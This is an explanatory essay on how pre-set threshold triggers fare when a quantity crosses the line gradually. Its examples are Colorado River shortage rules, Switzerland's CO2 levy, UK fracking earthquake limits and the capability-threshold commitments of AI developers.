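# What happens to threshold-triggered rules when the threshold is crossed gradually

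## What a pre-set trigger is and what slow crossing changes

A pre-set trigger is a rule, written in advance, that ties a specific action to a measured quantity crossing a threshold. Governments attach such rules to debt ratios, infection rates and reservoir levels, and since 2023 AI companies have written them for their models' capabilities. *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (Nie and Schultz, 2011) studies the plans of American land and wildlife agencies and calls a trigger a "pre-negotiated commitment" about how an agency will respond to monitoring results. In one case, Montana allowed a yearly wolf hunt once the state had more than 20 breeding pairs. In another, a 15 per cent fall in mule deer on a Wyoming gas field required the federal land agency to choose a remedy from a list.

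Rules like these are easy to apply when the quantity jumps past the threshold. Many quantities approach it gradually instead, and people then have to decide whether the rule has been triggered, and when.

### The parts of a trigger

Take an invented reservoir that supplies a city and the farms around it. In a wet decade, the regional water authority adopts this rule:

> If the lake's surface is below 300 metres above sea level on 1 September, the authority will cut deliveries to farms by 20 per cent for the next twelve months. The governor may suspend the cut during a declared food emergency.

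The indicator is the quantity the rule is based on, here the height of the surface on 1 September. The threshold is the value at which action is required, here 300 metres. The assessor is the person who reads the gauge and announces the result, such as the authority's chief hydrologist. The consequence is the action the rule requires, here the 20 per cent cut. The sentence about the governor is an escape clause, a provision written beforehand that allows someone to set the consequence aside in stated conditions.

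These parts are less obvious in real rules. At Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam on the Colorado River, the indicator under guidelines from 2007 has been a forecast of the lake's height. Each August the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dam, projects the level for the following 1 January, and a figure below 1,075 feet brings a "shortage condition" with cuts in supply. The Bureau of Reclamation (2026) applied exactly this step to set the lake's operation for 2026. The consequence also comes in stages. The Kiowa County Press reported that the mildest stage takes 21,000 acre-feet a year from Nevada's share, and that a fall below 1,050 feet takes another 4,000. (An acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot.)

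Consequences also differ in how much action they require. The invented authority has to order its cut. If the farms' contracts instead reduced every allotment on 1 October unless the board voted to stop it, the consequence would be self-executing, meaning it would take effect unless someone acted. Nie and Schultz found agency triggers ranging from detailed, legally binding commitments to vague ones that allow a choice of responses. A court approved a salmon plan for California's Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers because its monitoring, triggers and remedies were enforceable.

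### Targets, caps and discretion

If the authority had written only that it "aims to keep the lake above 300 metres", it would have set a target, which names a desired value but no action to take if it is missed. A cap forbids crossing the line, so nobody may draw the lake below 300 metres. A trigger allows the crossing and fixes what happens next. If the board looked at the lake every September and did what seemed best, it would be making a discretionary decision, however careful. Nie and Schultz use "trigger" more loosely. Their "red-light trigger" is a legal standard that no one may cross (a cap, in the terms used here), and their "yellow-light trigger" is a warning that calls for more protection.

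Rules in force tend to mix all of these. The US Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) govern 2027 and 2028. They restate an objective of releasing 8.23 million acre-feet a year from Lake Powell, upstream of Lake Mead. This is a target, which the guidelines acknowledge may not be possible to meet. They also allot Arizona, California and Nevada a combined 6.25 million acre-feet a year, which works much like a cap and does not change with Lake Mead's water level.

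Another trigger requires the Bureau of Reclamation to reduce releases from Lake Powell, to as little as 6.0 million acre-feet, if forecasts made from October to April put the lake below 3,510 feet. That is 20 feet above the level at which water can leave the dam only through its outlet works, which engineers worry may be unreliable in long use. A forecast below 3,500 feet at Lake Powell, or below 1,010 feet at Lake Mead, requires the Secretary of the Interior only to "consult and coordinate" with states and tribes. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) lists these levels as "elevation triggers", though crossing them requires no set cut. The Secretary also keeps full legal authority to act outside the guidelines in extraordinary circumstances. Predicting what such a rule will do therefore means checking what each threshold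 requires.

### If-then commitments, and why anyone binds themselves

In AI, a capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model's developer has said stronger safeguards are needed. An if-then commitment is a promise to apply stated safeguards, or to pause, if a model reaches that threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, set it out at length in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In Karnofsky's main example, the threshold (a "tripwire") is the ability to talk a malicious novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model can do this must make sure that users cannot get such help from it and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Otherwise, the developer should neither release the model nor even store it. Karnofsky also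 proposed a buffer, so that safeguards are due when tests suggest the tripwire is near, and an escape clause for when a rival without such commitments is close to building something stronger. In May 2024, according to the UK government, sixteen companies agreed to publish thresholds and to "not develop or deploy" a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve published policies, nine with capability thresholds and eight with conditions for halting development. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies usually assess their own models, using internal tests that outsiders can hardly check.

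Writing a trigger means giving up some freedom to decide later, which public agencies are reluctant to do. Nie and Schultz call the pursuit of discretion one of the most universal biases among agencies. The first reason to accept the limit anyway is timing. When the lake stands at 320 metres, the board can argue about how large a cut the region could bear, but at 299 metres it would be arguing about this year's crop with the farmers who own it in the room. Nie and Schultz quote the legal scholar Holly Doremus, who argues that for endangered species, agreeing on commitments beforehand lets the decision come before the heated controversy. Such commitments also give farmers, loggers and gas companies something to plan around, and give critics a text to hold the agency to.

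AI developers had further reasons. Anthropic (2026), which published the first such policy, describes it as an "internal forcing function" because staff built certain safeguards faster when the company could not launch a sufficiently capable model without them. Anthropic also hoped that rivals would copy the policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Karnofsky stressed the political advantage that people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who expect them never can sign the same conditional promise, since the doubters expect to pay for little more than the tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that a fixed condition keeps companies from spending on safeguards too early or too late.

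Most of these benefits depend on other people believing that the consequence will follow. A farmer who expects the board to relent will plant as usual. The forcing effect depends less on that belief, because the prospect of embarrassment may be enough to make a company's engineers work faster, even if nobody is certain the company will keep its promise.

### Gradual crossing

A threshold is crossed gradually when the steps toward it are so small, or the measurements so uncertain, that no single moment is clearly the crossing. Small steps and uncertain measurements often occur together, but they lead to different arguments.

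Suppose first that the gauge is accurate and the lake is shrinking gradually. Five successive September readings are 304.9, 303.1, 301.4, 300.3 and 299.8 metres. Nobody disputes the last figure, but it is only half a metre below the one before. The farms look the same in both years, yet a 20 per cent cut that was not due last autumn is due now. Nothing happens in the lake at 300 metres. Ecologists use "threshold" for a point where an ecosystem changes abruptly, but Nie and Schultz warn that the law often draws simple yes-or-no lines on a continuum. Lake Mead has also fallen gradually. The Bureau of Reclamation's August forecasts put it at 1,065.27 feet for the start of 2024, 1,062.32 feet for the start of 2025 and 1,055.88 feet for January 2026. The forecasts fell by about three feet and then about six and a half, towards the next stage of cuts at 1,050 feet.

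Suppose instead that the rule's threshold were a stored volume of 500 million cubic metres. Silt has been filling the lake bed since the last survey, so any estimate may be wrong by 20 million either way. The lake loses 10 million a year. For the four years in which the true volume falls from 520 to 480 million, an honest estimate could fall on either side of the threshold. In general, if readings can err by $e$ in either direction and the quantity moves by $s$ a year, this period of doubt lasts about $2e/s$ years, so it gets longer when change is slower and shorter when measurement is better.

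Measurements of AI capabilities have large errors, and the capabilities keep changing. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which models had clearly approached its thresholds but the company was unsure whether they had passed them. Its models do well on most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but those tests cannot show that it is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to resolve the question, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Karnofsky had written in 2024 that it would probably never be possible to fully rule out that a given model had reached a tripwire.

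A badly chosen baseline can hide a gradual crossing altogether. If the water authority had promised cuts whenever the lake fell more than five metres in a year, a lake losing two metres a year would drain without triggering them. The Frontier Model Forum calls this hazard "risk creep". Some companies judge a new model by how much risk it adds to what is already available, but a series of models that each add little may together add a great deal.

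If a gate fails instead and the lake drops 12 metres overnight, from 306 to 294, the hydrologist has no judgement to make. The fall is far larger than any error in the gauge, and everyone in the valley can see the mud. Karnofsky thought if-then commitments suited discrete dangers like this and fitted poorly with harms that build up over many smaller incidents.

### Four outcomes

In the September when the gauge reads 299.8 metres, the trigger is honoured as first written if the hydrologist announces the crossing and the authority cuts deliveries by 20 per cent for twelve months.

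The trigger is waived if the authority acknowledges that the threshold has been crossed but cancels, suspends or postpones the cut, perhaps until after the harvest. A cut of 10 per cent instead of 20 is a partial waiver, as is using the governor's escape clause to lift the cut for part of the year. Some waivers are permitted under conditions named in the rule and others break it, but in both cases farms get water that the cut would have withheld. Outright repeal is the extreme case, because it cancels this year's cut and every later one.

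The authority redefines the trigger if it changes the threshold, the indicator or the calculation when the lake is near the line or already past it. It could lower the threshold to 297 metres or, less obviously, replace the September reading with a five-year average. The average of the five readings above is 301.9 metres, so no cut falls due, and if the lake goes on losing 60 centimetres a year, the average will take two more years to drop below 300. Applying the old text to the new readings exposes a redefinition. There may still be an honest reason for it, such as a survey showing that the gauge is wrong, and a change made with the lake at 320 metres would be ordinary maintenance. AI developers revise their safety frameworks often, and Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found that 75 per cent of traced changes weakened or removed a commitment of some kind, thresholds included.

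Finally, the crossing may go undeclared. The hydrologist notes that 299.8 is within the error of the gauge, orders a new survey and reports in May, after the fields have been irrigated. Unlike with a waiver, nobody with authority has acknowledged that the threshold was crossed. This makes an undeclared crossing the hardest outcome to establish, because it takes outside evidence that the line was probably passed, and honest doubt can look the same to an outsider. The assessor may also have an interest in not declaring the crossing. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic itself argued that the very costly measures attached to its higher thresholds had given it an incentive not to declare them reached.

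One episode can have several of these outcomes. The hydrologist might stay silent for a year before the board adopts the five-year average, and the record should include both facts. An assessor may also apply the consequence without being able to tell whether the line has been passed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several AI developers did this in 2025, adding safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that further testing would show a crossing. Such cases are closest to the honoured ones, provided that the safeguards match those first written down.

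## Why a trigger may fail when the line is approached slowly

In the September when the hypothetical lake is at 299.8 metres, a water authority board member could argue for postponing the cut without saying anything false.

1. Each further step past the line does little harm.
2. The cut costs a great deal, and the cost falls due now.
3. The board is free to reconsider.
4. So postponing looks better than acting at every step, though the postponements together do great harm.

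A year later the gauge reads 299.2 and the same speech works again. This can happen without anyone being lazy or corrupt. It does require all three premises to be true, and each is true of only some triggers.

### Whether a small step is harmless

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), by the philosopher Warren Quinn, describes someone who agrees to wear a device that runs an electric current through the body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and neighbouring settings feel the same. Once a week the wearer may try out the settings, and must then either leave the dial where it was or move it up by one for 10,000 dollars. The wearer can never choose a lower setting. Each step seems to add no pain, yet a wearer who always accepts the money ends up with 10 million dollars and enough pain to want to give it all back to return to 0. White (2015) points out in *The Problem of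 Self-Torture* that the wearer's preferences are circular, because the wearer prefers each setting to the one below it but prefers 0 to 1,000.

Quinn thought most people were in this position with food, cigarettes and idle hours (Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, 2013, reprints the passage). People can reason the same way about limits on pollution. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) gives the example that a single drive for fun in a gas-guzzling car does the climate no meaningful harm. It adds that the reasons for a numerical limit are often too vague to rule out a slightly higher one. The authority's engineers can explain why the lake must not fall to 280 metres, but no study will show why 299.8 is worse than 300. Critics of the European Union's deficit limit of 3 per cent of GDP see the same problem with that figure.

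Budolfson's *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* (2024) sets out a reply on behalf of standard decision theory. Suppose every step adds the same amount of pain, while each further 10,000 dollars is worth a little less to someone who is already rich. The money outweighs the pain at first but must fall short of it later, so at some setting the next step is not worth taking, whether or not the wearer can feel it. Economists reason in the same way about pollution when they look for the level at which one more tonne does more harm than good. The idea that a step too small to notice still does harm seems right for most triggers, because instruments register changes that nobody can feel. A sixty-centimetre drop in the lake is a known volume of water, and the board can estimate how losing it will affect the next dry summer.

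However, people may not stop at the best point even if they know it exists. Budolfson considers a wearer who starts at the best setting, knows it, and gets a single offer of 10,000 dollars to go one step further. Accepting might still seem reasonable, since the difference in pain seems insignificant.

White also describes a view, held by the philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, that a series of choices can be a mistake even if no single choice is. Someone writing a book must type on many days, and a writer who never types has gone wrong even though missing any particular day wouldn't ruin the book. If they are right, an auditor who checked the board's decisions one year at a time would approve every one of them while the lake emptied. A trigger makes doing nothing in a particular September count as a failure.

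Even a short delay in acting can make a large difference when an indicator grows exponentially. If an epidemic doubles every week, a government that postpones restrictions for a week will face twice as many infections when it acts.

### What a year of delay costs

Suppose the cut will cost the valley 100 million dollars, once, whenever the board makes it, and each year of delay does 8 million of harm. At 5 per cent interest, a cost of 100 that falls due next year weighs as much as 95.2 does today. Someone comparing the two courses well beforehand finds that acting at the line costs 100 and that acting a year later costs

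$$8 + \frac{100}{1.05} \approx 103.2$$

and so writes a rule that requires the cut at once.

The board that meets when the lake reaches the line has to impose the 100 this year, on farmers it knows. Suppose it counts costs in later years at half their value, as members whose terms are about to end might do. Acting still costs 100, but waiting now seems to cost only

$$8 + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{100}{1.05} \approx 55.6$$

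Waiting looks better by more than 44 million, and the calculation is identical a year later. Giving future costs half weight did no harm beforehand, because both costs were then in the future and halving both didn't change which was larger.

A weight of one half is severe, but any weight below about 0.97 makes waiting look better, because the two courses differ by only 3.2 million before the weight is applied. One year's delay is a small mistake, but the board can repeat it every year. Ten years of delay bring the total to about 126 million, and never acting costs 168 million. Even a board that foresaw this might not act. If its members expected that no later board would ever make the cut, they would count 8 million for this year plus half of the 160 million that follows. That total of 88 million is still less than the 100 million cost of acting now.

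If the cut cost 15 million and the yearly harm were still 8 million, the board would put the cost of waiting at 15.1 million and would act. With these rates, delay is a mistake whenever the yearly harm exceeds about 5 per cent of the cost of acting, but the board keeps delaying until it exceeds about 52 per cent. Splitting a large cut into stages, as the rules for Lake Mead do, therefore helps only if the early stages cost little relative to the harm they prevent.

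If the harm is 8 million in the first year and grows by 8 million each year, a board that always expects to act next year postpones the cut six times and makes it in the seventh September. By then the total has reached about 218 million, compared with 100 million for acting at the start. So where harm rises with each step, the argument predicts a response, though a late and expensive one.

### Freedom to reconsider

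The board in this example is impatient, but Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a plan can fail even when the decider gives the future its full weight. In this problem, now called time inconsistency, the plan that was best when someone made it is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain. The government would rather have no houses there, and it would not build levees to protect empty land. Once houses exist, protecting them is worth the expense. Builders know this, so they build, and army engineers follow with dams and levees. The government does what is best in the circumstances at each point, yet the outcome is worse than if it had been unable to change its mind. The loss arises because people act on what they expect the government to do later, and Kydland and Prescott stress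 that it is "not due to myopia".

Farmers can do the same to the water authority. Those who believe in the cut will grow annual crops, which they can leave unplanted in a dry year. Those who expect the board to relent may plant almond trees, which take years to mature and die without water. Suppose the trees raise the cost of the cut from 100 million to 200 million. Acting a year later then costs $8 + 200/1.05 \approx 198.5$ million, so the farmers' disbelief leads even a perfectly patient board to wait. A slow approach makes this more likely because it gives growers years to plant, which they would not have if a gate failed overnight.

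Some rules leave the people who apply them much freer to postpone action than others. If postponing the cut would break the farms' contracts or a court order, the impatient board has to add the cost of the breach to its 55.6 million, and it will cut once that cost exceeds 44.4 million. If the cut takes effect automatically, anyone who wants to stop it needs a vote. But a legislature can usually rewrite its own rules, as the US Congress did in 1987 with the deficit targets it had enacted in 1985. People who sincerely meant to follow a rule when they wrote it may also change their minds. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that a nation may threaten war in earnest and still think better of it when the moment comes.

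### When nobody knows where the danger lies

So far, the board has known how much harm each year of delay will do. With a fishery or an ice sheet, most years of delay may instead do no harm, but one may push the system past a tipping point, whose position nobody knows, and cause ruinous damage all at once.

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg turned this into a game, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play in groups of ten, with instructions that did not mention the climate. Each player could put up to ten chips into a common pot at €0.10 each, and up to ten more at €1 each. Before contributing, each player proposed a group total and pledged an individual amount, neither of which was binding. Each player received €0.05 for every chip in the pot, but lost €15 if the pot fell short of the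 tipping point. Some groups knew that the tipping point was 150 chips. Others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the number after everyone had contributed.

Eight of the ten groups that knew the tipping point avoided crossing it. Of the ten that knew only its range, nine were certain to fall short, and the other had a 93 per cent chance of falling short and did so when the wheel was spun. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect. When the players knew that they needed 150 chips but not whether they stood to lose €10 or €20, all ten groups succeeded.

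In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then added three narrower ranges, with ten new groups for each.

| Position of the tipping point (chips) | Average group pledge | Average paid in | Groups that removed the risk | Players who paid at least their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 151 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
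| 140 to 160 | 151 | 117 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 154 | 113 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 158 | 77 | none | 18% |

Cooperation breaks down between the second row and the third, as their theory predicted. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 comes back. If the tipping point may lie anywhere in a range of $R$ chips, and the group is already within that range, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by $1/R$. Disaster costs each player €15 in every version, so the chip is worth $15/R$ euros to its buyer, which exceeds €0.95 only when $R$ is below 15.8. The chip is worth €1.50 to the buyer with a range of 10, but only €0.75 with a range of 20. In the second case a selfish player keeps the money, although the chip would have been worth €7.50 to the ten players together. A wider range divides the same loss into smaller steps, and once the steps are small enough, no single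 player gains by paying to avoid one.

Players who faced the widest range of possible tipping points pledged slightly more than those who knew the exact figure, but contributed about half as much. They could have agreed on a target of 200 chips, which would have made everyone safe, and 29 per cent of them proposed it. But missing an agreed target carried no automatic penalty, unlike missing a known tipping point, and the players did not keep to their agreement.

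The players were students who played once for small sums, and a single water board has no direct counterpart to the free riding among ten players. The result is most relevant to rules that several parties have to keep together, such as climate treaties or promises by rival AI developers to pause. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reviews this research and notes that players who face an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than players who face none, so the result isn't an argument against having thresholds.

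### What a slow approach makes easier

There are good reasons to think gradual crossings are easier to handle. A board that watches the lake fall from 304.9 metres to 299.8 over four years has time to buy out willing farmers, line leaking canals and warn growers against planting trees. These steps make the cut less harmful, so the board is less tempted to postpone it. After an overnight collapse, the board would have to make the cut without these preparations.

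Time may also bring better information. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether this helps, using 240 people in groups of six, who paid into a fund over ten rounds and lost 90 per cent of their remaining money if the fund fell short. Some groups knew that they needed 120 dollars. The rest knew only that the figure lay between 0 and 240. After the fifth round, some of these learned that it lay between 84 and 156, and others that it lay between 108 and 132. Nine of the ten fully informed groups paid at least 120 dollars, compared with three of the ten that learned nothing more, four of the ten given the wider range and seven of the ten given the narrower one. With so few groups, the gap between three and seven could still be chance. Only two of the ten groups given the narrower range paid the 132 dollars that would have removed the risk. A late improvement in measurement therefore probably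 helps if it is large. Barrett and Dannenberg warn that real early warnings may come when few options remain, and Anthropic had the same timing problem with its laboratory trial.

Schelling's work suggests another reason for optimism, because it implies that a line's arbitrariness can protect it. A limit of 300 metres is no better than 299, but a board that gives up 300 has no obvious place to stop, and its members can see this. Schelling argued that people who must settle on something together tend to choose a conspicuous point, now called a focal point, because each expects the others to choose it. The forum post *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* quotes a passage in which negotiators end up with something "as crudely simple as equal shares". Barrett and Dannenberg's players also favoured equal shares when the tipping point was 150, and more than half of them paid in exactly 15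 chips, a tenth of the total. When groups needed 155 to be safe, no equal share in whole chips added up to 155, and fewer groups reached it.

A focal point only works if people can see when someone has left it. Schelling also described a child whose parents have forbidden going into the water, in a passage reprinted on the website Athenarium. The child sits on the bank with bare feet submerged, then stands up, then wades about, and before long the parents are calling out not to swim beyond their sight. "In the water" was too vague to enforce at any of these stages, and a rule about dry feet would have been easier. Similarly, a gauge reading of 299.8 metres, with an error of half a metre either way, leaves the board arguing about whether the level has crossed the threshold.

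Finally, a threshold set in ignorance should change as people learn more. Budolfson points out that a wearer at setting 0 has never lived with the pain or the money and can't know where the best setting lies. The resulting advice is to keep going until one can tell that one has passed the best setting, and then stop. Budolfson compares this to a game that pays 10,000 dollars a day until a hidden date and takes away 100 dollars a day after it. The advice suits that game because overshooting loses little and shows at once. It would be terrible advice if the amounts were reversed, and nearly as bad with a lagging indicator, which shows a change only some time after it has happened. Still, Budolfson is right that it is unwise to stick rigidly to a first guess, and a water authority that chose 300 metres before anyone had surveyed the lake bed should be able to correct the figure.

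### Telling learning from backsliding

A board that has learned something and a board that is afraid to act can look alike to outsiders, since both announce a new threshold and give reasons for it. Three questions help to tell them apart.

One test is whether the reason for the change is new. Quinn's own solution to the puzzle, which White quotes, was that a reasonable strategy "that correctly anticipated all facts" remains binding. The farmers' losses fail this test because the board knew about them when it chose 300 metres. A survey that finds silt under the gauge passes. The test is much easier to apply if the people who wrote the rule also wrote down what they expected. One weakness is that people look for new facts when they want them. A board that orders surveys only in dry years will collect new reasons that all support changing the rule in the same direction.

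If every change to a rule loosens it, that may be a sign of backsliding. An authority that was as likely to set the line too strictly as too loosely should find mistakes of both kinds. If each of five corrections had an even chance of going either way, all five would loosen the rule about once in 32 times. Even a longer run can have an innocent explanation, because an authority that knew little may have added a safety margin, and learning more would then usually loosen the rule. The early AI safety frameworks may be a case of this, so Zhu's finding that three in four traced changes weakened some commitment is grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove backsliding. An authority that adds a margin can avoid this doubt by saying so at the start and naming the evidence that would justify removing the margin.

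One test of a change to the rule is whether the board would have made the same change if the indicator had been moving away from the line. The five-year average spares the farms when the lake is falling, but in a recovery it would keep deliveries low after the lake had risen back above 300 metres. A board that wants the average in both situations is smoothing out noisy readings. If it would have rejected the average while the lake was rising, it chose the result first and then found a method that gives it. Nobody can observe what the board would have done, but there is indirect evidence, such as whether anyone had proposed the average while the lake stood at 320 metres.

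A silt survey may be sound even if the board would never have paid for it in a wet year. The board can then accept the survey's figure for future Septembers and still make this year's cut under the old one.

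## Triggers that were carried out

Under a strict reading of the definition, a trigger is honoured only if the assessor kept to the method of calculation in place before the indicator came near the threshold, and the government acted in full, on the due date and for as long as the rule required. A government that acted late, acted only in part or used a recalculated figure does not meet the definition, even if it had good reasons.

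The test applies to each crossing separately, and it does not measure success. An authority can follow a trigger exactly and still not prevent the harm it was meant to prevent.

Switzerland, England, the Colorado River states and New York City all carried out a trigger when its condition was met. Cases chosen for that reason can show how triggers come to be carried out, but not how often.

### The Swiss levy on heating fuels

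Switzerland has charged a levy on heating oil, gas and coal since 2008, set in francs per tonne of CO2 released. The rate rose from 12 francs to 36 by 2010. The current law, the *Federal Act of 23 December 2011 on the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2011, in English at droit-bilingue.ch), kept 36 francs as the base and allowed the Federal Council, the Swiss government, to raise the rate to as much as 120 francs if emissions from heating fuels missed their interim targets.

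The Act only permitted a rise in the levy. The government gave up that discretion in the ordinance implementing the Act, under which the levy "shall be increased" on set dates if emissions exceed set shares of their 1990 level. The table gives the steps in the *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2012, text from droit-bilingue.ch) and the rates that followed.

| Date of the step | Emissions that counted | Rate due, in francs per tonne | Rate that followed |
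|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | 2012 | 60 if above 79% of the 1990 level | 60 |
| January 2016 | 2014 | 72 if above 76%, 84 if above 78% | 84 |
| January 2018 | 2016 | 96 if above 73%, 120 if above 76% | 96 |
| January 2022 | 2020 | 120 if above 67% | 120 |

In 2016 and 2018 a bigger miss would bring a bigger rise, so a small overshoot didn't cost as much as a large one.

The Swiss government added the last step late because it had no legal basis for one until parliament extended the country's climate targets by a year, a change that took effect on 1 January 2021. By then 2020, the year that counted, was over, but nobody had published its emissions figures. The federal government later reported that 2020 emissions were 31 per cent below the 1990 level, short of the 33 per cent target. Swissinfo (2021) noted that this was no better than in 2019.

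Switzerland's CO2 levy rose from 96 to 120 francs a tonne on 1 January 2022. The timing was awkward, because on 13 June 2021 voters had narrowly rejected a new CO2 Act that would have let the levy go as high as 210 francs, and opponents had campaigned on the cost. But the rise was automatic, so to stop it the government would have had to publicly amend its own ordinance. Doing so would not have saved households much. Burning a litre of heating oil releases about 2.65 kilograms of CO2, so the extra 24 francs a tonne added a little over 6 centimes a litre, and the state pays back about two-thirds of the revenue.

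After that rise, the rule could not increase the levy again, because 120 francs was the legal ceiling. UREK-N's *Verlängerung des Reduktionszieles im geltenden CO2-Gesetz* (2021), a report by the environment committee of the lower house, records that a minority of members wanted a new ceiling of 145 francs, to apply if emissions missed further interim targets, but the majority refused. When the government sent parliament a longer-term bill in 2022, it proposed no new or higher levies because of the objections that had defeated the previous bill, according to Année Politique Suisse's *Ausgewählte Beiträge der Schweizer Politik*. Parliament passed the revised Act in March 2024, for the years from 2025. In *Das neue CO2-Gesetz ist wirksam und vernünftig*, economiesuisse, the main business federation, welcomed the decision to keep the levy at 120 francs.

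The Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *CO2 statistics* now states that the law provides for no further increase in the levy. The revised ordinance includes a guideline that emissions from buildings should be 50 per cent below the 1990 level by 2030, compared with 44 per cent below in 2022, but missing it would no longer trigger an increase. Switzerland followed the old rule at all four steps, including the one that came six months after a lost referendum. Stopping at 120 francs did not redefine the rule, because that limit had been in the Act from the start, but Switzerland chose not to renew the rule.

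### Earthquakes at Preston New Road

Fracking forces liquid into shale at high pressure to crack the rock and release gas, and it can set off earthquakes. It did so in 2011 at Preese Hall, near Blackpool in north-west England, and work stopped while the government took advice on a magnitude limit. A study for the operator, Cuadrilla, had proposed 1.7. The government's reviewers checked that limit against the Preese Hall record and found that it would not have required any action before the magnitude 2.3 tremor on 1 April 2011. They recommended 0.5 instead. Drill or Drop's *The shadow of Preese Hall over UK fracking regulations* (2018) reports that Ed Davey, then energy secretary, confirmed the 0.5 limit in December 2012.

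Under the rule, known as the traffic light system, the operator carries on as normal if a tremor is below magnitude 0 and proceeds with caution from 0 up to 0.5. At 0.5 or above, it must stop pumping, reduce the pressure in the well and wait at least 18 hours while the regulator, the Oil and Gas Authority, compares the tremor with the operator's approved plan.

Cuadrilla began fracking at Preston New Road, also near Blackpool, in mid-October 2018. On 19 October a tremor reached magnitude 0.3, which looked like an amber light, but the company said it didn't count because no liquid was being pumped at the time. Drill or Drop's *What does a red light mean for fracking* (2018) found that the approved plan did limit the traffic light system to periods of pumping. DeSmog's *Who Decides When Fracking Starts and Stops After an 'Earthquake'?* (2018) describes a process in which Cuadrilla monitored,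 reported and assessed its own tremors while the regulator oversaw its work. However, the British Geological Survey published its own readings, so a red light would have been hard to hide.

The red lights came quickly. Tremors of magnitude 0.76 and 0.78 occurred on consecutive days in late October, the second just after pumping had ended. In *Update minor seismic events recorded in Preston New Road area*, the regulator, the Oil and Gas Authority, called such tremors expected but confirmed that they required a pause. A tremor of 1.1 followed on the Monday, causing what The Independent counted as the third halt in two weeks. On 14 December, a tremor of 0.9 stopped work again for at least 18 hours, as the regulator announced in *Hydraulic fracturing at Preston New Road update*.

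Cuadrilla obeyed the rule but campaigned against it. It said the repeated stops kept it from fracking the well properly, and in early 2019 it asked for an urgent review of the limit. The industry argued that tremors too weak to matter were breaching the limit. In its *Statement on the micro-seismic events in Lancashire yesterday*, the trade body UK Onshore Oil and Gas cited scientists who say that people don't normally feel earthquakes below magnitude 2. Natascha Engel, the government's commissioner for shale gas, resigned in April 2019, saying the limit amounted to a ban. Ministers declined to raise the limit.

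When fracking resumed in August 2019, a magnitude 1.55 tremor halted it for 18 hours. A company spokesperson quoted in The Canary compared the tremor to someone dropping a large bag of shopping. On 26 August, more than two days after the last pumping, people felt an earthquake of magnitude 2.9. Each whole unit of magnitude means ten times the ground movement, so the ground moved about 250 times as much as it would in a tremor at the limit. The regulator, the Oil and Gas Authority, suspended work while it reviewed the plan (*Hydraulic fracturing at Preston New Road suspended*), and Cuadrilla never restarted.

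In November 2019 the UK government imposed a moratorium on fracking in England after the regulator concluded that nobody could reliably predict the size of earthquakes caused by fracking. Liz Truss's government lifted the moratorium in September 2022, and Rishi Sunak's government restored it a month later.

On the strict test, the operator and the regulator honoured the trigger at each of these halts, despite open pressure to relax it. But it did not prevent an earthquake larger than the one that had led to its adoption. Stopping the pumps at 0.5 helps only if the tremors stop when the pumping does, and in August 2019 they didn't. In that respect the tremors were a lagging indicator. Ministers imposed the moratorium at their discretion, and it went well beyond anything the traffic light required.

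### Shortage on the Colorado River

The rules for Lake Mead have come under more strain than either of these, and it is harder to say whether the federal government honoured them. On 16 August 2021 the Bureau of Reclamation forecast that the lake would start 2022 at 1,065.85 feet, below the 1,075-foot line, and declared the first shortage in the river's history. Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation announces 2022 operating conditions for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2021) set out the cuts for 2022:

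| | Cut in acre-feet | Share of yearly allotment |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 512,000 | 18% |
| Nevada | 21,000 | 7% |
| Mexico | 80,000 | 5% |

These cuts were larger than those in the 2007 guidelines, which took 320,000 acre-feet from Arizona and 13,000 from Nevada at this level. In 2019, when the lake was already close to the threshold, the states had agreed to a drought plan that added 192,000 acre-feet for Arizona and 8,000 for Nevada, starting at 1,090 feet. They therefore made the rule stricter as the lake approached the threshold. The threshold stayed at 1,075 feet and the original cuts took effect in full and on time, so the trigger was carried out at the first crossing.

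Breedlove (2021), a water lawyer in Phoenix, pointed out in *Reclamation Declares Tier 1 Shortage on Colorado River for 2022* that the same study projected the lake would be consistently below 1,050 feet, where the second stage of cuts begins, by April 2023.

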